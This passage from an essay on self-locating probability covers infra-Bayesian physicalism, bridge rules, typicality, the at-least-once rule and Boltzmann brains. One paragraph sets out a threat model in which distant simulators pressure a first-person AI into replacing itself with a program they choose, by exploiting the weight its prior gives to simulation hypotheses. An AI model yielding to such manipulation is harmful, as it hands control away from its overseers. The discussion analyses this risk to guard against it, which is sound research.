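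The objection also applies to Finney's version, because his random draw selects a single moment. It doesn't apply in the same way to Hutter's, in which the second program prints a whole stream of observations, because a prior over streams gives probabilities for the next observation in the usual way. Rice's page suggests that following one observer through time also takes a shorter description than locating each of their moments separately.

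Even so, the answer depends on how the program follows people. A program that uses one bit at each duplication to choose whom to follow gives the original a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. One that goes straight to time 2 and numbers the people there gives each of them 1/3. The universal prior contains both programs, with weights that depend on the machine. After many duplications, each survivor could compare their own record with the two predictions, but survivors would reach different conclusions because every possible record would belong to somebody.

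## Finding the agent through the computations a world runs

The odds a two-part hypothesis gives depend on how its second program finds and follows people. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel proposed in 2021, has no second program. The agent looks for itself using its own source code, which it already has. If a world runs this code on some input, the agent exists in that world and observes that input. Kosoy and Appel hoped that dropping the bridge rule would also fix the faults they saw in first-person priors, such as doubting physics whenever someone covers a camera.

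### Hypotheses about programs and physics

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about what programs output and what state the physical world is in. Let Γ be the set of possible output tables, each listing an output for every program. Only one table is right, and the others contain errors such as 7 × 9 = 42. Let Φ be the set of possible physical states, each covering the whole history of a universe. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe tennis balls and another quantum fields.

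The belief has to link programs to physics. If someone types 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the number on the screen should match the table's entry for 7 × 9. The tables also list outputs for programs that never finish. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, because the agent can never get evidence about those entries.

The agent's source code is one of these programs. It takes the history of observations and actions as input and returns the next action. An agent can obtain its own code by quining, a standard way for a program to reproduce its own text.

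To find out whether a world runs a program, the agent checks whether the world would be different if the program had a different output. In Kosoy's example, the agent's code receives the sight of a red room as input and outputs either "lift the left hand" or "lift the right hand". If the physical world would be the same either way, nothing in it depends on this computation, so the agent has no reason to think it is there looking at a red room. If the world would be different, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

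This test also rules out the string of all whole numbers, which contains a record of the agent's entire life. The string would be the same even if the agent's code produced different outputs, so it gives no sign of running the code. Hutter could exclude the string only by counting the bits needed to locate the record.

### Why one distribution is not enough

"Infra-Bayesian" in the name refers to an earlier theory in which an agent's belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, a state economists call Knightian uncertainty, and judges each choice by its worst expected loss across the set. Suppose it knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. If rain would cause a loss of 10, the agent counts the expected loss as 6, using the 60% chance.

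Kosoy and Appel developed the theory for worlds too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to match. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a sequence in which the even-numbered bits follow a rule and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent has considered. An ordinary Bayesian agent's errors about the odd bits can stop it from ever learning the rule for the even ones. An agent that uses a set of distributions can learn that rule without committing to probabilities for the odd bits. An agent that is part of its world always has this problem to some degree, since it cannot hold a complete model of something larger than itself.

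Physicalism also needs sets of distributions to express the claim that a world isn't running a program. To claim this is to claim that the program's output could change from 0 to 1 while everything physical stayed the same. A single distribution fixes the probability of each output. Changing 0 to 1 would raise the probability of output 1 above its fixed value, so the agent can't allow any of the probability to move this way, and every program more or less counts as running. A set containing every way of dividing the probability between the outputs allows the change, because the result is another distribution in the set.

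The same openness lets the agent consider its options. It leaves the output of its own code undecided, then works out what would follow from each action.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a belief about programs and physics and works out which programs the physical world runs. It adds a set α of output tables to each possibility, giving triples (y, α, x), where y is the true output table, x is the physical state, and α contains every table the physical world does not rule out. If all the tables in α give the same output for a program, the world runs that program, and Kosoy and Appel call it realized.

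Marcus Ogren illustrates α with multiplication in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). If every table in α has 7 × 9 = 63, the world has computed the product. If one table gives the product as 16 and another as 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody can have worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or even arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

In symbols, let Θ be the hypothesis, a set of ways to distribute weight over pairs (y, x). The weights may add up to less than one, and if Θ contains some assignment of weights, it also contains every smaller one. An assignment ω of weights to triples belongs to the bridge transform Br(Θ) if y is in α wherever ω gives any weight, and if, for every function s from Γ to Γ,

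pr χ (s × id) ω ∈ Θ

The operations apply from right to left. First, s × id replaces the table y with s(y) and leaves α and x unchanged. Then χ deletes every triple in which the new table is not in α. Finally, pr drops α, which leaves weights on pairs of a table and a physical state. The condition therefore means that wherever the physical world leaves an output open, the agent can change that output and its hypothesis still allows the result.

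Suppose there is only one program, the agent's code with the red room as input. Output 0 stands for the left hand and output 1 for the right. The only physical fact is whether a lamp is on, and the agent's hypothesis does not constrain the output.

| Physical outcome | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lamp off | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
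| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Let u be the weight on "lamp on, and the program is not realized". If the program is not realized, the agent can set its output to 0 or 1 without changing anything physical, so u can't exceed the probability of "lamp on" under either output. Those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, so u is at most 0.2. The probabilities of "lamp off" are 0.3 and 0.8, so the weight on "lamp off, and the program is not realized" is at most 0.3. The program is therefore unrealized with probability at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. In general, the maximum is one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the share of probability they don't have in common and is also 0.5 here.

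The program would certainly be running if the lamp were always on for one output and always off for the other, but it might not be running if the lamp behaved the same way for both.

The figure of 0.5 is only a maximum because a closer look at the world could reveal more. Suppose a finer description includes which of two switches is warm, and the left switch is warm exactly when the output is 0. Then the two distributions don't overlap, and the program is certain to be running. Closer inspection can reveal computations that a coarse description missed, but it can never rule out others hidden in still smaller details.

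### Choosing what to do

A policy π specifies an action for every history. If the prior gives hypothesis Θᵢ a weight wᵢ, the loss of a policy is

Loss(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ max Σ ω(y, α) L(y, α)

where the maximum is over those ω in Br(Θᵢ) that are consistent with the agent following π. The agent chooses the policy with the smallest loss. L is its loss function, which depends on what programs output and which of them the world runs.

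Suppose the agent cares only about its own experience. Its loss is 1 if it doesn't exist, 0.2 if it lifts its left hand in the red room, and 0.6 if it lifts its right hand there. In the lamp world, the worst case is a 0.5 chance that the code doesn't run, so the loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 for the left hand and 0.8 for the right. The choice therefore changes the loss by 0.2. It would change the loss by 0.4 in a world certain to run the code, and not at all in a world with no sign of running it.

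A theory that makes the agent's existence likely therefore has more influence on what the agent does. Kosoy and Appel think this is the right way to credit evolution for explaining why we exist. It also matters less whether existence is evidence or background. Discarding the worlds without the agent would multiply the weight of all the others by the same factor, so it wouldn't change any choice under a given prior.

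The agent never updates its prior. It chooses a whole policy in advance, but worlds that don't run its code on a given history don't affect its choice of what to do after that history. This has much of the same effect as updating.

But someone could run the code on false memories, and an agent that treated such runs like any others could never trust what it remembered. Kosoy and Appel therefore require the agent to follow its policy only where the world has also run the code on every earlier part of the history and the code chose the remembered actions. Sleep or a general anaesthetic doesn't break this continuity, because the history resumes where it stopped. They similarly require any computer the agent uses to have given it correct results so far.

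### One copy or eighty

The set α records whether a world runs a program but not how many times. When making decisions, the agent therefore treats a world with eighty identical copies of itself the same as a world with one. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking when two copies become one. Two servers running the same program in separate rooms look like two copies of it, and perhaps they still do side by side. But if a single machine computes every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays, it is hard to say whether it runs one copy or two. The same view settles Christiano's case of the computer two atoms thick, because splitting the computer changes nothing as long as at least one layer keeps running the program.

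Suppose a computer running the agent's code watches each cell in the ring of 1,024. After 1,000 whites, 24 cells fit the agent's observations under the copying rule and 1,023 fit them under the fixed rule, which gave a two-part agent odds of 43 to 1 in favour of the fixed rule. Under both rules, at least one computer runs the code on a history of 1,000 whites, so a physicalist agent, which ignores the number of copies, appears to lose this evidence.

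Kosoy and Appel have a partial answer for copies with different histories. In their version of a selfish loss function, the best-off copy determines the loss. Suppose a world runs the agent in a green room as well as the red one, and the loss in the green room is only 0.1. The overall loss is then 0.1 whichever hand the agent lifts in the red room, so this world has no influence on the choice. They expect worlds that run the agent on very many different histories to lose influence in this way, since everything happens there whatever the agent does. The copying rule runs the code on 1,024 different histories and the fixed rule on only two, so the effect may well favour the fixed rule. But its size depends on what the agent cares about, and the definitions don't set it at 43 to 1.

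### What follows from the definitions, and what is still a hope

Kosoy and Appel proved that, for finite sets of programs and states and a finite lifetime, applying the bridge transform and then dropping α returns the original hypothesis. Under the same conditions, removing distributions from a hypothesis or moving to a finer physical description, as with the warm switch, never adds possibilities to its transform.

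They also proved that the theory reproduces the ordinary division between agent and environment as a special case. They turned an ordinary hypothesis about an environment into a physicalist one by leaving the agent's policy unspecified, and every policy had the same worst-case loss under both. This holds even if the agent has a computer, as long as the programs on it are unrelated to the agent's own code. But if the agent simulates itself, it should expect to experience the simulations, and the two frameworks no longer agree.

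These results show that the theory is consistent and loses nothing in familiar cases. They don't show that a physicalist agent learns faster, a claim that was much of the original case against bridge rules. Kosoy told Filan that simple guarantees seemed achievable, such as that an agent able to learn which universe it is in through a harmless experiment should do about as well as if it had known from the start. She later concluded that agents cannot in general learn about the physical universe, because some actions are irreversible, and shifted the aim to learning about mathematics on a computer. In 2025, Ogren still described the missing theory of learning as the biggest hole in the framework.

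Nor has anyone proved that physicalist agents resist simulation hypotheses. If a simulation's easily read output made the bridge rule 100 bits shorter, a first-person AI would give the simulation 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. Kosoy worries that distant simulators could exploit this by predicting disaster unless the AI replaced itself with a program of their choosing. A physicalist agent has no bridge rule to shorten, so it would not give the simulation this extra weight. Kosoy and Appel claim only that such hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly likely. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree with one another, which would stop an AI from concluding that it was in a simulation when its user had no reason to think so.

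It is also unclear whether this approach eliminates the bridge rule. In the lamp example, the hypothesis stated how the lamp depends on the agent's code. Stating this for a real robot could take as many bits as a bridge rule. The hope is that the hypothesis would not have to state it, because the laws of physics would lead to a planet, then to engineers, and then to a robot whose circuits compute the code, and the dependence would follow mathematically. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls such an account a "theory of origin" and acknowledges that nobody has formalised the notion.

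The same work applies the bridge transform to quantum mechanics, where some quantities have no joint probabilities because nobody can measure them together. The hypothesis gives each measurable quantity its usual quantum probabilities and leaves all the correlations between them open. Even with a single two-state particle, the world may run the agent on both outcomes, whereas in the Copenhagen interpretation each observation has only one. Kosoy had expected the two to largely agree outside exotic experiments. The theory therefore resembles the many-worlds interpretation, except that only some of the branches run, and the theory gives probabilities for which ones. It is almost certain that no copy of the agent observes an outcome that is very improbable in the Copenhagen interpretation. The best achievable long-run loss also matches the Copenhagen one if the agent can always get from any state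 to any other. These are successes for a definition that nobody designed around quantum mechanics, but the model builds in a division between agent and environment that the full theory is supposed to do without.

### Whether the theory is impartial

The agent uses its source code to find itself in a world, to decide which actions it is responsible for, and, if it is selfish, to define its losses. But the code need not appear in the hypotheses or their prior weights, so two agents with different programs can start with the same prior over worlds and differ only in what they look for there. This satisfies the demand for impartial laws. The demand for equal odds does not apply, because an agent with several identical copies never asks which one it is.

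Leaving the agent's source code out of the prior also helps protect the agent from concluding that physics changes when its camera is covered. A law like that has to pick out this particular agent, and Kosoy and Appel estimate that this takes about as many extra bits as the source code contains. If they are right, the protection grows with the length of the agent's program and is weak when the program is short.

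The loss function depends only on which computations the world runs, and not everyone will welcome the consequences. An agent that cared directly about physical things would need rules for translating quarks into, say, paperclips, and these rules would bring back the problems of bridge rules. So a physicalist agent that wants paperclips has to want the world to run computations that describe paperclips. It cannot prefer a real paperclip to a perfect simulation of one. It also cannot distinguish a quantum world that simulates a classical one from a classical world that simulates a quantum one, if both run the same programs.

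Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which programs a world runs. The bridge transform works on a hypothesis, which includes the agent's beliefs about mathematics. If 7 × 9 = 63 is certain under the hypothesis, every table in α has that entry, so the world counts as having computed the product. An agent that didn't know its multiplication tables might find no sign of the computation in the same world.

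They tentatively reply that the agent is itself physical. Once it has learnt that 7 × 9 = 63, that fact is physically present in its memory, and anyone who knows about the agent should agree. This works for the world the agent lives in, but not for a lifeless universe that it merely considers. There, the agent's knowledge of multiplication would make the product count as computed although nothing in that universe stores it. This may matter little in practice, since a selfish agent's choices don't depend on lifeless universes. But if whether a world counts as having computed something varies with the mathematics one happens to know, it isn't a purely third-person fact about that world.

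### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, so a wish for a program not to run can never guide the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent in the lamp world hates the red room, so that its loss is 1 if it sees the room and 0 if it doesn't exist. The worst case is now that the code is certainly running, which the transform always allows. The loss is then 1 whichever hand the agent lifts, and it would still be 1 if the lamp had no connection with the code.

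Kosoy and Appel call the resulting restriction the monotonicity principle. With the true output table held fixed, running more programs can never make things worse by the agent's standards. An agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green one must rank seeing neither as the worst outcome and seeing both as the best. Any selfish agent must rank death as the worst possible outcome, and can never count an extra copy of itself as a harm, even if the copy is miserable. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it values, and adding a separate world full of suffering cannot be bad overall.

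These consequences are hard to accept. Most people can imagine a life worse than death, and wanting nobody to run a program that simulates torture seems coherent. Kosoy and Appel offered several responses, and thought the most likely was that humans are not perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make us so. That may explain where our preferences came from, but it gives us no reason to abandon them.

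They also considered that the formalism might be wrong. Another suggestion was that an agent can never be sure what follows death, because it has never died before. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, death is not quite the worst case, and a preference for death over suffering could reflect confidence that nothing comes after. But someone can want to end another person's torment without having any view about an afterlife. The remaining option was to accept the principle and its consequences.

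### Ogren's revision

Ogren's version drops the monotonicity principle. He credits Kosoy with the mathematics. He calls the original transform "liberal" because it allows that any program might be running. His "conservative" transform starts from the members of the liberal one in which α is as large as the hypothesis permits, so that a program runs only if something in the hypothesis requires it. If the lamp behaves the same way whatever the agent's code outputs, then under the conservative transform the code isn't running. With this transform, an agent can prefer a world without the torture program to a world with it.

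Ogren also describes directly which beliefs about programs are acceptable. The true table must always be one that the physical world leaves open. If the physical world leaves several tables open, the belief must allow for each being the true one. An agent therefore can't be confident that 7 × 9 = 63 in a world where nothing has computed it. If whether one program runs depends on a second program having a certain output, the second must be running too, at least in part. Mixing two acceptable beliefs gives another acceptable belief, which Ogren takes as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

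The conservative transform loses one of the original theorems, which held that narrowing a hypothesis under the liberal transform never adds a possibility. Suppose there are two possible output tables and only one physical state, and the agent knows nothing about which table is right. The conservative transform then implies that physics has no connection with computation, so nothing is running. If the agent becomes certain of the first table, the transform implies that the world has computed the answer, a possibility it excluded when the agent knew less. The revision therefore makes the doubt about objectivity worse, because learning some mathematics can now reverse the conclusion about what a world runs while its physical description stays the same.

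Kosoy thinks that a weak form of the monotonicity principle still holds for what an agent can learn. An agent can observe that a program is running somewhere, but it can't rule out a program hidden in details that nobody has examined. Its confidence that nothing is suffering in those details has to come from its prior.

Under the revision, the agent also no longer has to judge a world by its best-off copy. If a world runs the agent in both a red room and a green one, the loss function can average the two outcomes or use the worse one. The theory doesn't favour either choice. It still counts eighty identical copies in the red room as one.

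## Setting the odds among observers who cannot tell themselves apart

A physicalist agent that counts eighty identical copies as one never has to ask which copy it is. The question matters for most other agents, because copies with exactly the same evidence can have different futures. In the ring with a single black spot, for example, an agent that had seen a hundred whites had to assign odds to the 924 cells where it might be, at one of which it would see black next.

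The obvious choice is to give each observer equal odds. The philosopher Adam Elga made this a principle, which *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) quotes as "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." It applies only to observers in the same world whose experiences are indistinguishable, so it doesn't settle how to compare worlds with different numbers of observers. People dispute the principle even within one world.

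### Testing a theory together with its odds

Srednicki and Hartle treat equal odds as one assumption among many. Suppose a universe contains N copies of everything we have recorded. A xerographic distribution (the name refers to photocopying) is a set of N probabilities that add up to one, where ξ_A is the probability that we are copy A. The chance that we will observe q is then a sum over the copies:

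P(we observe q) = Σ ξ_A P(copy A observes q)

If the odds are equal, every ξ_A is 1/N. Physics doesn't fix these numbers, so Srednicki and Hartle hold that observations can test a theory only together with a xerographic distribution. They call the pair a framework.

In the ring, equal odds give the agent a 1/924 chance of seeing black at the next tick. Suppose a rival distribution puts half its weight on the cell that is about to turn black. If the agent then sees white, the evidence favours equal odds by almost two to one. Both frameworks use the same rule, so the observation changes only the support for each distribution. Srednicki and Hartle would give the theory and the distribution separate priors, multiply them, and compare the frameworks using Bayes' theorem. They object only to giving one distribution a probability of 1 in advance.

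In practice, Hartle has often used equal odds. Hartle, Hawking and Hertog used them throughout *The No-Boundary Measure in the Regime of Eternal Inflation* (2010) and called them the "simplest and least informative assumption". Srednicki and Hartle also accept that every laboratory experiment relies on them. In a very large universe, many copies of a laboratory measure the same constant, and a few get badly misleading results by chance. Physicists assume theirs is not one of these. Since the laboratories are physically alike, nothing about them could justify unequal odds.

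### Jovians and the at-least-once rule

Hartle and Srednicki attacked typicality directly in *Are We Typical?* (2007), two years before they proposed frameworks. They imagined two theories of how intelligent life develops, one predicting that Jupiter's atmosphere contains far more intelligent beings than Earth does, the other that it contains none. The physicist Sean Carroll gives a numerical version in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), in which the two theories start out equally probable and Jovians, if they exist, make up 99% of the solar system's intelligent beings. Someone who treats being human as the result of a random draw gives it a 1% chance if Jovians exist and a 100% chance if they don't. The probability of Jovians then falls from 50% to about 1%, although nobody has looked at Jupiter.

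Hartle and Srednicki found this absurd and called the mistake the selection fallacy, which means calculating as though some physical process had picked us at random when we have no evidence of one. The 1% would be correct if an outside agency had drawn one being from the whole solar system and found a human, but humans who notice that they are human have not carried out a draw. They added that both of them are human, and that this clearly doesn't justify multiplying 1% by 1%. This is true but doesn't prove much. Even a being drawn at random would probably have co-authors of its own species, so someone who believed in the draw wouldn't count the second human as independent evidence either.

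In place of the draw, Hartle and Srednicki proposed to use only what we know for certain, which is that our data occur at least once somewhere in the universe. They illustrated this at-least-once rule with a universe that goes through a series of cycles, each either red or blue. In each cycle there is a probability p that an observer exists to see the colour. If a theory contains N_R red cycles, the probability that somebody sees red is

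1 − (1 − p)^(N_R)

Suppose we see red, p is 1%, and we are comparing a theory in which every cycle is red with one in which 1% are.

| Cycles in total | Somebody sees red, if all are red | Somebody sees red, if 1% are red | Odds in favour of "all red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 9.6% | about 10 to 1 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 to 1 |

In the larger universe, seeing red is no evidence, even though 99% of the observers would see blue if the second theory were true. Hartle and Srednicki accepted this in 2007. By the time they wrote about frameworks, they had concluded that the rule cannot distinguish between theories of a very large universe.

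The physicist Don Page replied in *Typicality Defended* (2007) that the probabilities a theory gives to all the possible data sets should add up to one. The at-least-once rule fails this test. If 1% of 100,000 cycles are red, somebody almost certainly sees red and somebody almost certainly sees blue, so the two probabilities add up to about two. Both can happen in the same universe, whereas Bayes' rule uses the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives, such as the colours one observer might see. Page did agree with Hartle and Srednicki that a theory isn't wrong merely because it makes us atypical.

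Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, make a similar point with a textbook problem. One urn holds two white balls and eight black ones, and another holds eight white and two black. If someone picks an urn at random and draws a white ball, the probability that it came from the mostly black urn is 1/5. A person who used only what the draw made certain would conclude that the urn had contained at least one white ball. That was already true of both urns, so they would keep the probability at 1/2. Azhar and colleagues add that physicists publish error bars with 68% or 95% confidence but never with certainty. If physicists used only certainties, they would learn nothing about a radioactive sample's decay rate from watching it decay, except that the rate isn't zero. These objections to the at-least-once rule seem decisive to me, but they don't explain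 the Jovians.

### Equal odds before looking

Azhar and colleagues propose a Principle of Self-Locating Indifference. Under this principle, an observer should make predictions as if she had been drawn at random, with equal chances, from all the observers a theory describes who share her subjective state. That state is everything she believes at a given moment about herself and her surroundings, whether true or false. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) points out that a preference for equal odds doesn't by itself determine which observers to include. Azhar and colleagues choose the narrowest class of observers they can, which avoids having to decide whether Neanderthals are enough like us to count.

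The odds have to be set before the observer looks. If 1% of observers will see red, someone who has not yet seen the colour of her cycle has a 1% chance of seeing red. Seeing red then favours "all red" over "1% red" by 100 to 1, however large the universe is. But setting equal odds among only the observers who have already seen red, as one of Srednicki and Hartle's distributions does, reproduces the at-least-once rule. Those observers all have the same data, so no choice of odds among them can make the data more or less probable.

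The odds also depend on whether one counts observers or occupied regions. Suppose a universe has as many red regions as blue ones, but each red region holds a million observers and each blue region holds one. If every observer has equal odds, one is almost certainly in a red region. Srednicki and Hartle's model includes only whether a region is occupied, so the probability of red is one half. Azhar and colleagues criticise the same model for assigning some first-person probability to the discovery that no observers exist, which nobody could make.

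Their principle doesn't imply that Jupiter is empty, because it assigns equal odds only among indistinguishable observers, and humans have never been in the same subjective state as creatures floating in Jupiter's atmosphere. Azhar and colleagues agree that the original conclusion is absurd. They say the same reasoning would lead us to expect to be single-celled organisms, since most living things are.

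They changed the story so that their principle would apply. On one theory, the Earth has 100 billion people who carry an undetectable "jovian gene" and 100 million who don't. On the other, it has only the 100 million without the gene. Nobody has counted the population. A patient catches a rare flu, and the only drug for it cures carriers in three days but gives everybody else a painful rash for a month. The patient gets the rash, which had a probability of 1/1,001 if the carriers exist and was certain if they don't. A doctor who was 99% confident that the carriers existed should now be only 9% confident. Here it seems right to infer that the larger population probably doesn't exist, because for all anyone knew, the patient could have been a carrier.

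*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) tries to justify including the Jovians again by using a case of amnesia. If you forgot where you were born, you would think a populous country more likely than a small one, and the paper argues that someone who reached the same knowledge in another way should make the same inference. It extends this to people on other planets and then to other observers. But the dispute is about whether someone who always knew they were human should reason like someone who has just found out.

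### Five clones and a hat

To answer the charge of a selection fallacy, Azhar and colleagues imagine scientists who put a man to sleep, make five clones of him and kill the original. The clones wake in identical rooms, numbered 1 to 5 in order of creation, and cannot see the numbers. The scientists also shuffle the numbers 1 to 5 randomly and assign one to each clone. Everyone agrees that a clone should give each shuffled number a probability of 1/5. No random process determined the rooms, so the charge would seem to rule out doing the same for the room numbers.

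The clones may bet on either number, winning $10 for a right guess and losing $1 for a wrong one. The scientists then clone each clone and repeat the process for 100 rounds in all, leaving 5¹⁰⁰ clones. In every round all the clones make the same guess, so a fifth of them are right. A clone comes out ahead with ten or more right guesses, and 99.77% of them do, whichever of the two numbers they bet on. If the scientists labelled the two kinds of number X and Y, the clones could pool all their records and still not work out which had come from the shuffle. Azhar and colleagues conclude that there is no relevant difference between the two kinds of number.

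This shows that equal odds need no physical draw, and that nobody has to imagine a disembodied soul landing in one of the rooms. It doesn't quite show that the room number and the shuffled number have the same status. Even if a clone is 40% confident of being in room 1, he must give each shuffled number a probability of 1/5, because the shuffle treats all the rooms alike. Nothing similar requires him to give each room equal odds.

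The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin offered a simpler argument from counting. At a conference, 80% of the people wear white hats and 20% wear black ones, and nobody can see their own. Everyone has to bet £100 on the colour of their hat. If they all bet on white, 80% win, compared with half if they bet at random. After 20 such conferences, 99.7% of those who always bet on white have made money.

Azhar and colleagues extend this to science, arguing that equal odds maximise the expected share of observers who reach correct conclusions. In their example, observers all over a universe measure a constant with an error of about 1%. Some assume that they are typical. Others assume that their readings will tend to be 10% higher than the theory predicts, and correct for it. Those who assume they are typical have a 95% chance of getting within 2% of the true value, while the others have a chance of about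 3 in 10¹⁵. The example clearly shows why scientists avoid biased measurements, but the observers who applied the correction had no reason in their physics to do so.

### Is a good average a reason for one observer?

An observer wants to know whether she is likely to be right, but she learns from the argument only how many observers will be right. To treat the share of observers who are right as her own probability of being right, she has to assume that she is equally likely to be any of them. Measuring success by that share gives each observer the same weight, so anyone who uses this measure has already assumed equal odds.

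Suppose the clone who is 40% confident of being in room 1 can win $2 if he is there and will lose $1 if he isn't. By his odds the bet is worth 20 cents on average, so he takes it. If all five clones do the same, one wins $2 and the other four lose $4 between them. The group loses money, as Carlsmith's two selves did when they favoured the room with the shorter name. But a clone who cares only about his own winnings can reply that the bet is still good by his odds. If he cares about the others too, their losses give him a reason to refuse it, but not necessarily to change his mind about which room he is in.

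The hundred rounds provide a better argument, because each clone can check his odds against his own past. A typical clone will have woken in room 1 about 20 times. That record is about 9,400 times more probable if his chance was 20% each time than if it was 40%. A clone who had started undecided between the two, as Srednicki and Hartle recommend, would now be almost certain of equal odds. About 1% of the clones would have woken in room 1 thirty times or more and would favour the 40% figure, but people who toss fair coins face the same risk of being misled.

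We have no such record in cosmology, because nobody has copied us a hundred times and told us where we woke each time. For a single universe, the argument for equal odds is that we have no reason to think we are one copy rather than another. That argument is respectable, but it doesn't depend on counting winners.

### Could the right odds save any theory?

Azhar and colleagues also warn that science would become nearly impossible if everyone could choose their own xerographic distribution. Suppose our data are extremely rare under a theory, but the universe is so large that they occur somewhere. If we pair the theory with a distribution that puts us among the few who see such data, the framework predicts them almost perfectly. The same method could make nearly any theory predict that the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 5 degrees. Similarly, if a million people each toss a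 coin 20 times, somebody will probably get 20 heads, but none of them should expect beforehand to be that person.

Srednicki and Hartle have a partial defence, since each distribution must also be given a prior. Under a simplicity prior, a distribution that puts the agent at one particular cell of the ring takes 10 bits to specify. This lowers its prior by a factor of 1,024, which cancels the most it could gain by predicting the data better. The penalty is much less effective when the unusual observers are easy to describe. "Whoever gets only heads" takes about as many bits for 2,000 tosses as for 20, while the gain doubles with every toss. Srednicki and Hartle therefore also need a rule against distributions defined in terms of the result.

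Azhar (2015), in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, had earlier compared equal odds with the alternatives, using the red and blue cycles. For any fixed theory, equal odds over everyone who sees our data made the data at least as probable as any other distribution did. Srednicki and Hartle had called a result of this kind trivial, because nobody in that class could have seen anything else. When Azhar also let the theory vary, other frameworks sometimes made the data more probable. The table shows the probability that we see red, which is again our data, for three of his frameworks in a universe of three cycles. As before, p is the chance that a cycle has observers.

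| Red cycles in the theory | Equal odds over | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Observers who see red | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| The first two | All observers in the first two cycles | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Any two | All observers | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Azhar concluded that we should find the framework with the highest posterior probability and infer from it how typical we are. His *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) adds that we can neither assume typicality nor ignore it, because it affects what a theory predicts. But the table is weak evidence against equal odds. The framework in the second row does better than the one in the first because its theory has more red cycles. If we keep that theory and give equal odds to everyone who sees red, the probabilities are again 0.75 and 0.96, so leaving out the third cycle did not raise them. By 2026 Azhar himself was defending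 equal odds, with Guth and Namjoo.

### Boltzmann brains as a test

The best case for unequal odds comes from Boltzmann brains. If the standard model of cosmology is right and empty space is stable, the universe will expand forever, and its nearly empty space will keep a tiny temperature. Random fluctuations will then occasionally assemble brains with any possible memories, including yours. This is extremely rare, but time is unlimited, so such brains will eventually outnumber ordinary observers by any factor, and equal odds then imply that you are almost certainly one of them.

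Srednicki and Hartle keep the cosmology but change the odds, choosing a xerographic distribution that is zero except near a Big Bang, where ordinary observers are much more common than Boltzmann brains. A Boltzmann brain's next observations would almost certainly be disordered, so a framework with equal odds makes no firm predictions. The restricted framework predicts that science will carry on as usual, and it gains support each time science does. They accept that we do not know whether we are Boltzmann brains.

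Azhar and colleagues keep equal odds among observers who share your state, and conclude that a theory full of Boltzmann brains is not worth pursuing, though nobody can show that it is false. Suppose one theory has no Boltzmann brains, another has a million for every ordinary observer who shares your state, and you start with even odds between the two theories. The chance that the second theory is true and you are an ordinary observer is then about one in two million. If you are a Boltzmann brain instead, your memories of physics are accidents and you cannot do science. Carroll similarly calls theories full of Boltzmann brains cognitively unstable, meaning that they cannot be both true and justifiably believed.

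This is good advice about which theories to work on, but an agent still has to decide how probable the theory is. Waiting a second to see whether the room dissolves does not settle the matter. Under equal odds, the room staying put is strong evidence against being a Boltzmann brain. But the universe also contains brains with false memories of that quiet second, and they match the agent's new state. The principle requires the agent to work out its odds afresh at each moment, so it faces the same threat again. The same difficulty affects Srednicki and Hartle's successful predictions, because a Boltzmann brain could remember those too.

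*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that there is no reason to judge a cosmology by how many Boltzmann brains it contains. A reasoner with no preference for simple hypotheses would have to conclude that it was probably a Boltzmann brain even in a universe that contained none. With a simplicity prior, observers regard themselves as ordinary even if they know that their universe is full of such brains. This approach gives up equal odds among observers who cannot tell themselves apart. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how Müller avoids the choice, by denying that you are any of the copies.

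### Giving deceived observers less weight

The draft paper *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, examines what happens if a prior openly favours observers who are not deceived. It starts from a stronger form of equal odds, on which any two centres in the same world get the same prior, even if their evidence differs. Suppose ordinary scientific methods support a cosmology in which most observers with your evidence are hallucinating. Under equal odds, you can reject that cosmology or conclude that you are probably hallucinating, but you can't accept it and still think you are one of the few who aren't.

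Some common replies to scepticism would justify trusting your own mind but not the minds of your duplicates. One is that you have to trust your own mind, since otherwise you couldn't inquire into anything. But if you give equal odds to being any of them, you have to treat all these minds alike, which has strange results. If engineers were about to perfect a way of keeping brains in vats and feeding them false experiences, a person who insisted on trusting their own senses would have to expect the technology to fail, or humanity to end first.

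Dogramaci and colleagues therefore consider multiplying the prior of each deceived centre by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The factor has to be very small to be useful. With a million Boltzmann brains for each ordinary observer, a discount of 0.1 still leaves you only a 1 in 100,001 chance of being ordinary. To be 99% confident, you would need a discount of about one in a hundred million.

A discount also interferes with ordinary chances. In the main example, an undeceived observer lives in a green room on Monday and dies that night. Someone then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a new observer spends Tuesday in a white room under green light and wrongly thinks the walls are green. If it lands tails, the new observer spends Tuesday in a green room. With a discount of 0.1, heads and tails each have probability 1/2. The two observers in each case split that 1/2 in proportion to their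 weights.

| Observer | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20/44 | 11/44 |
| Tuesday | 2/44 (deceived) | 11/44 |

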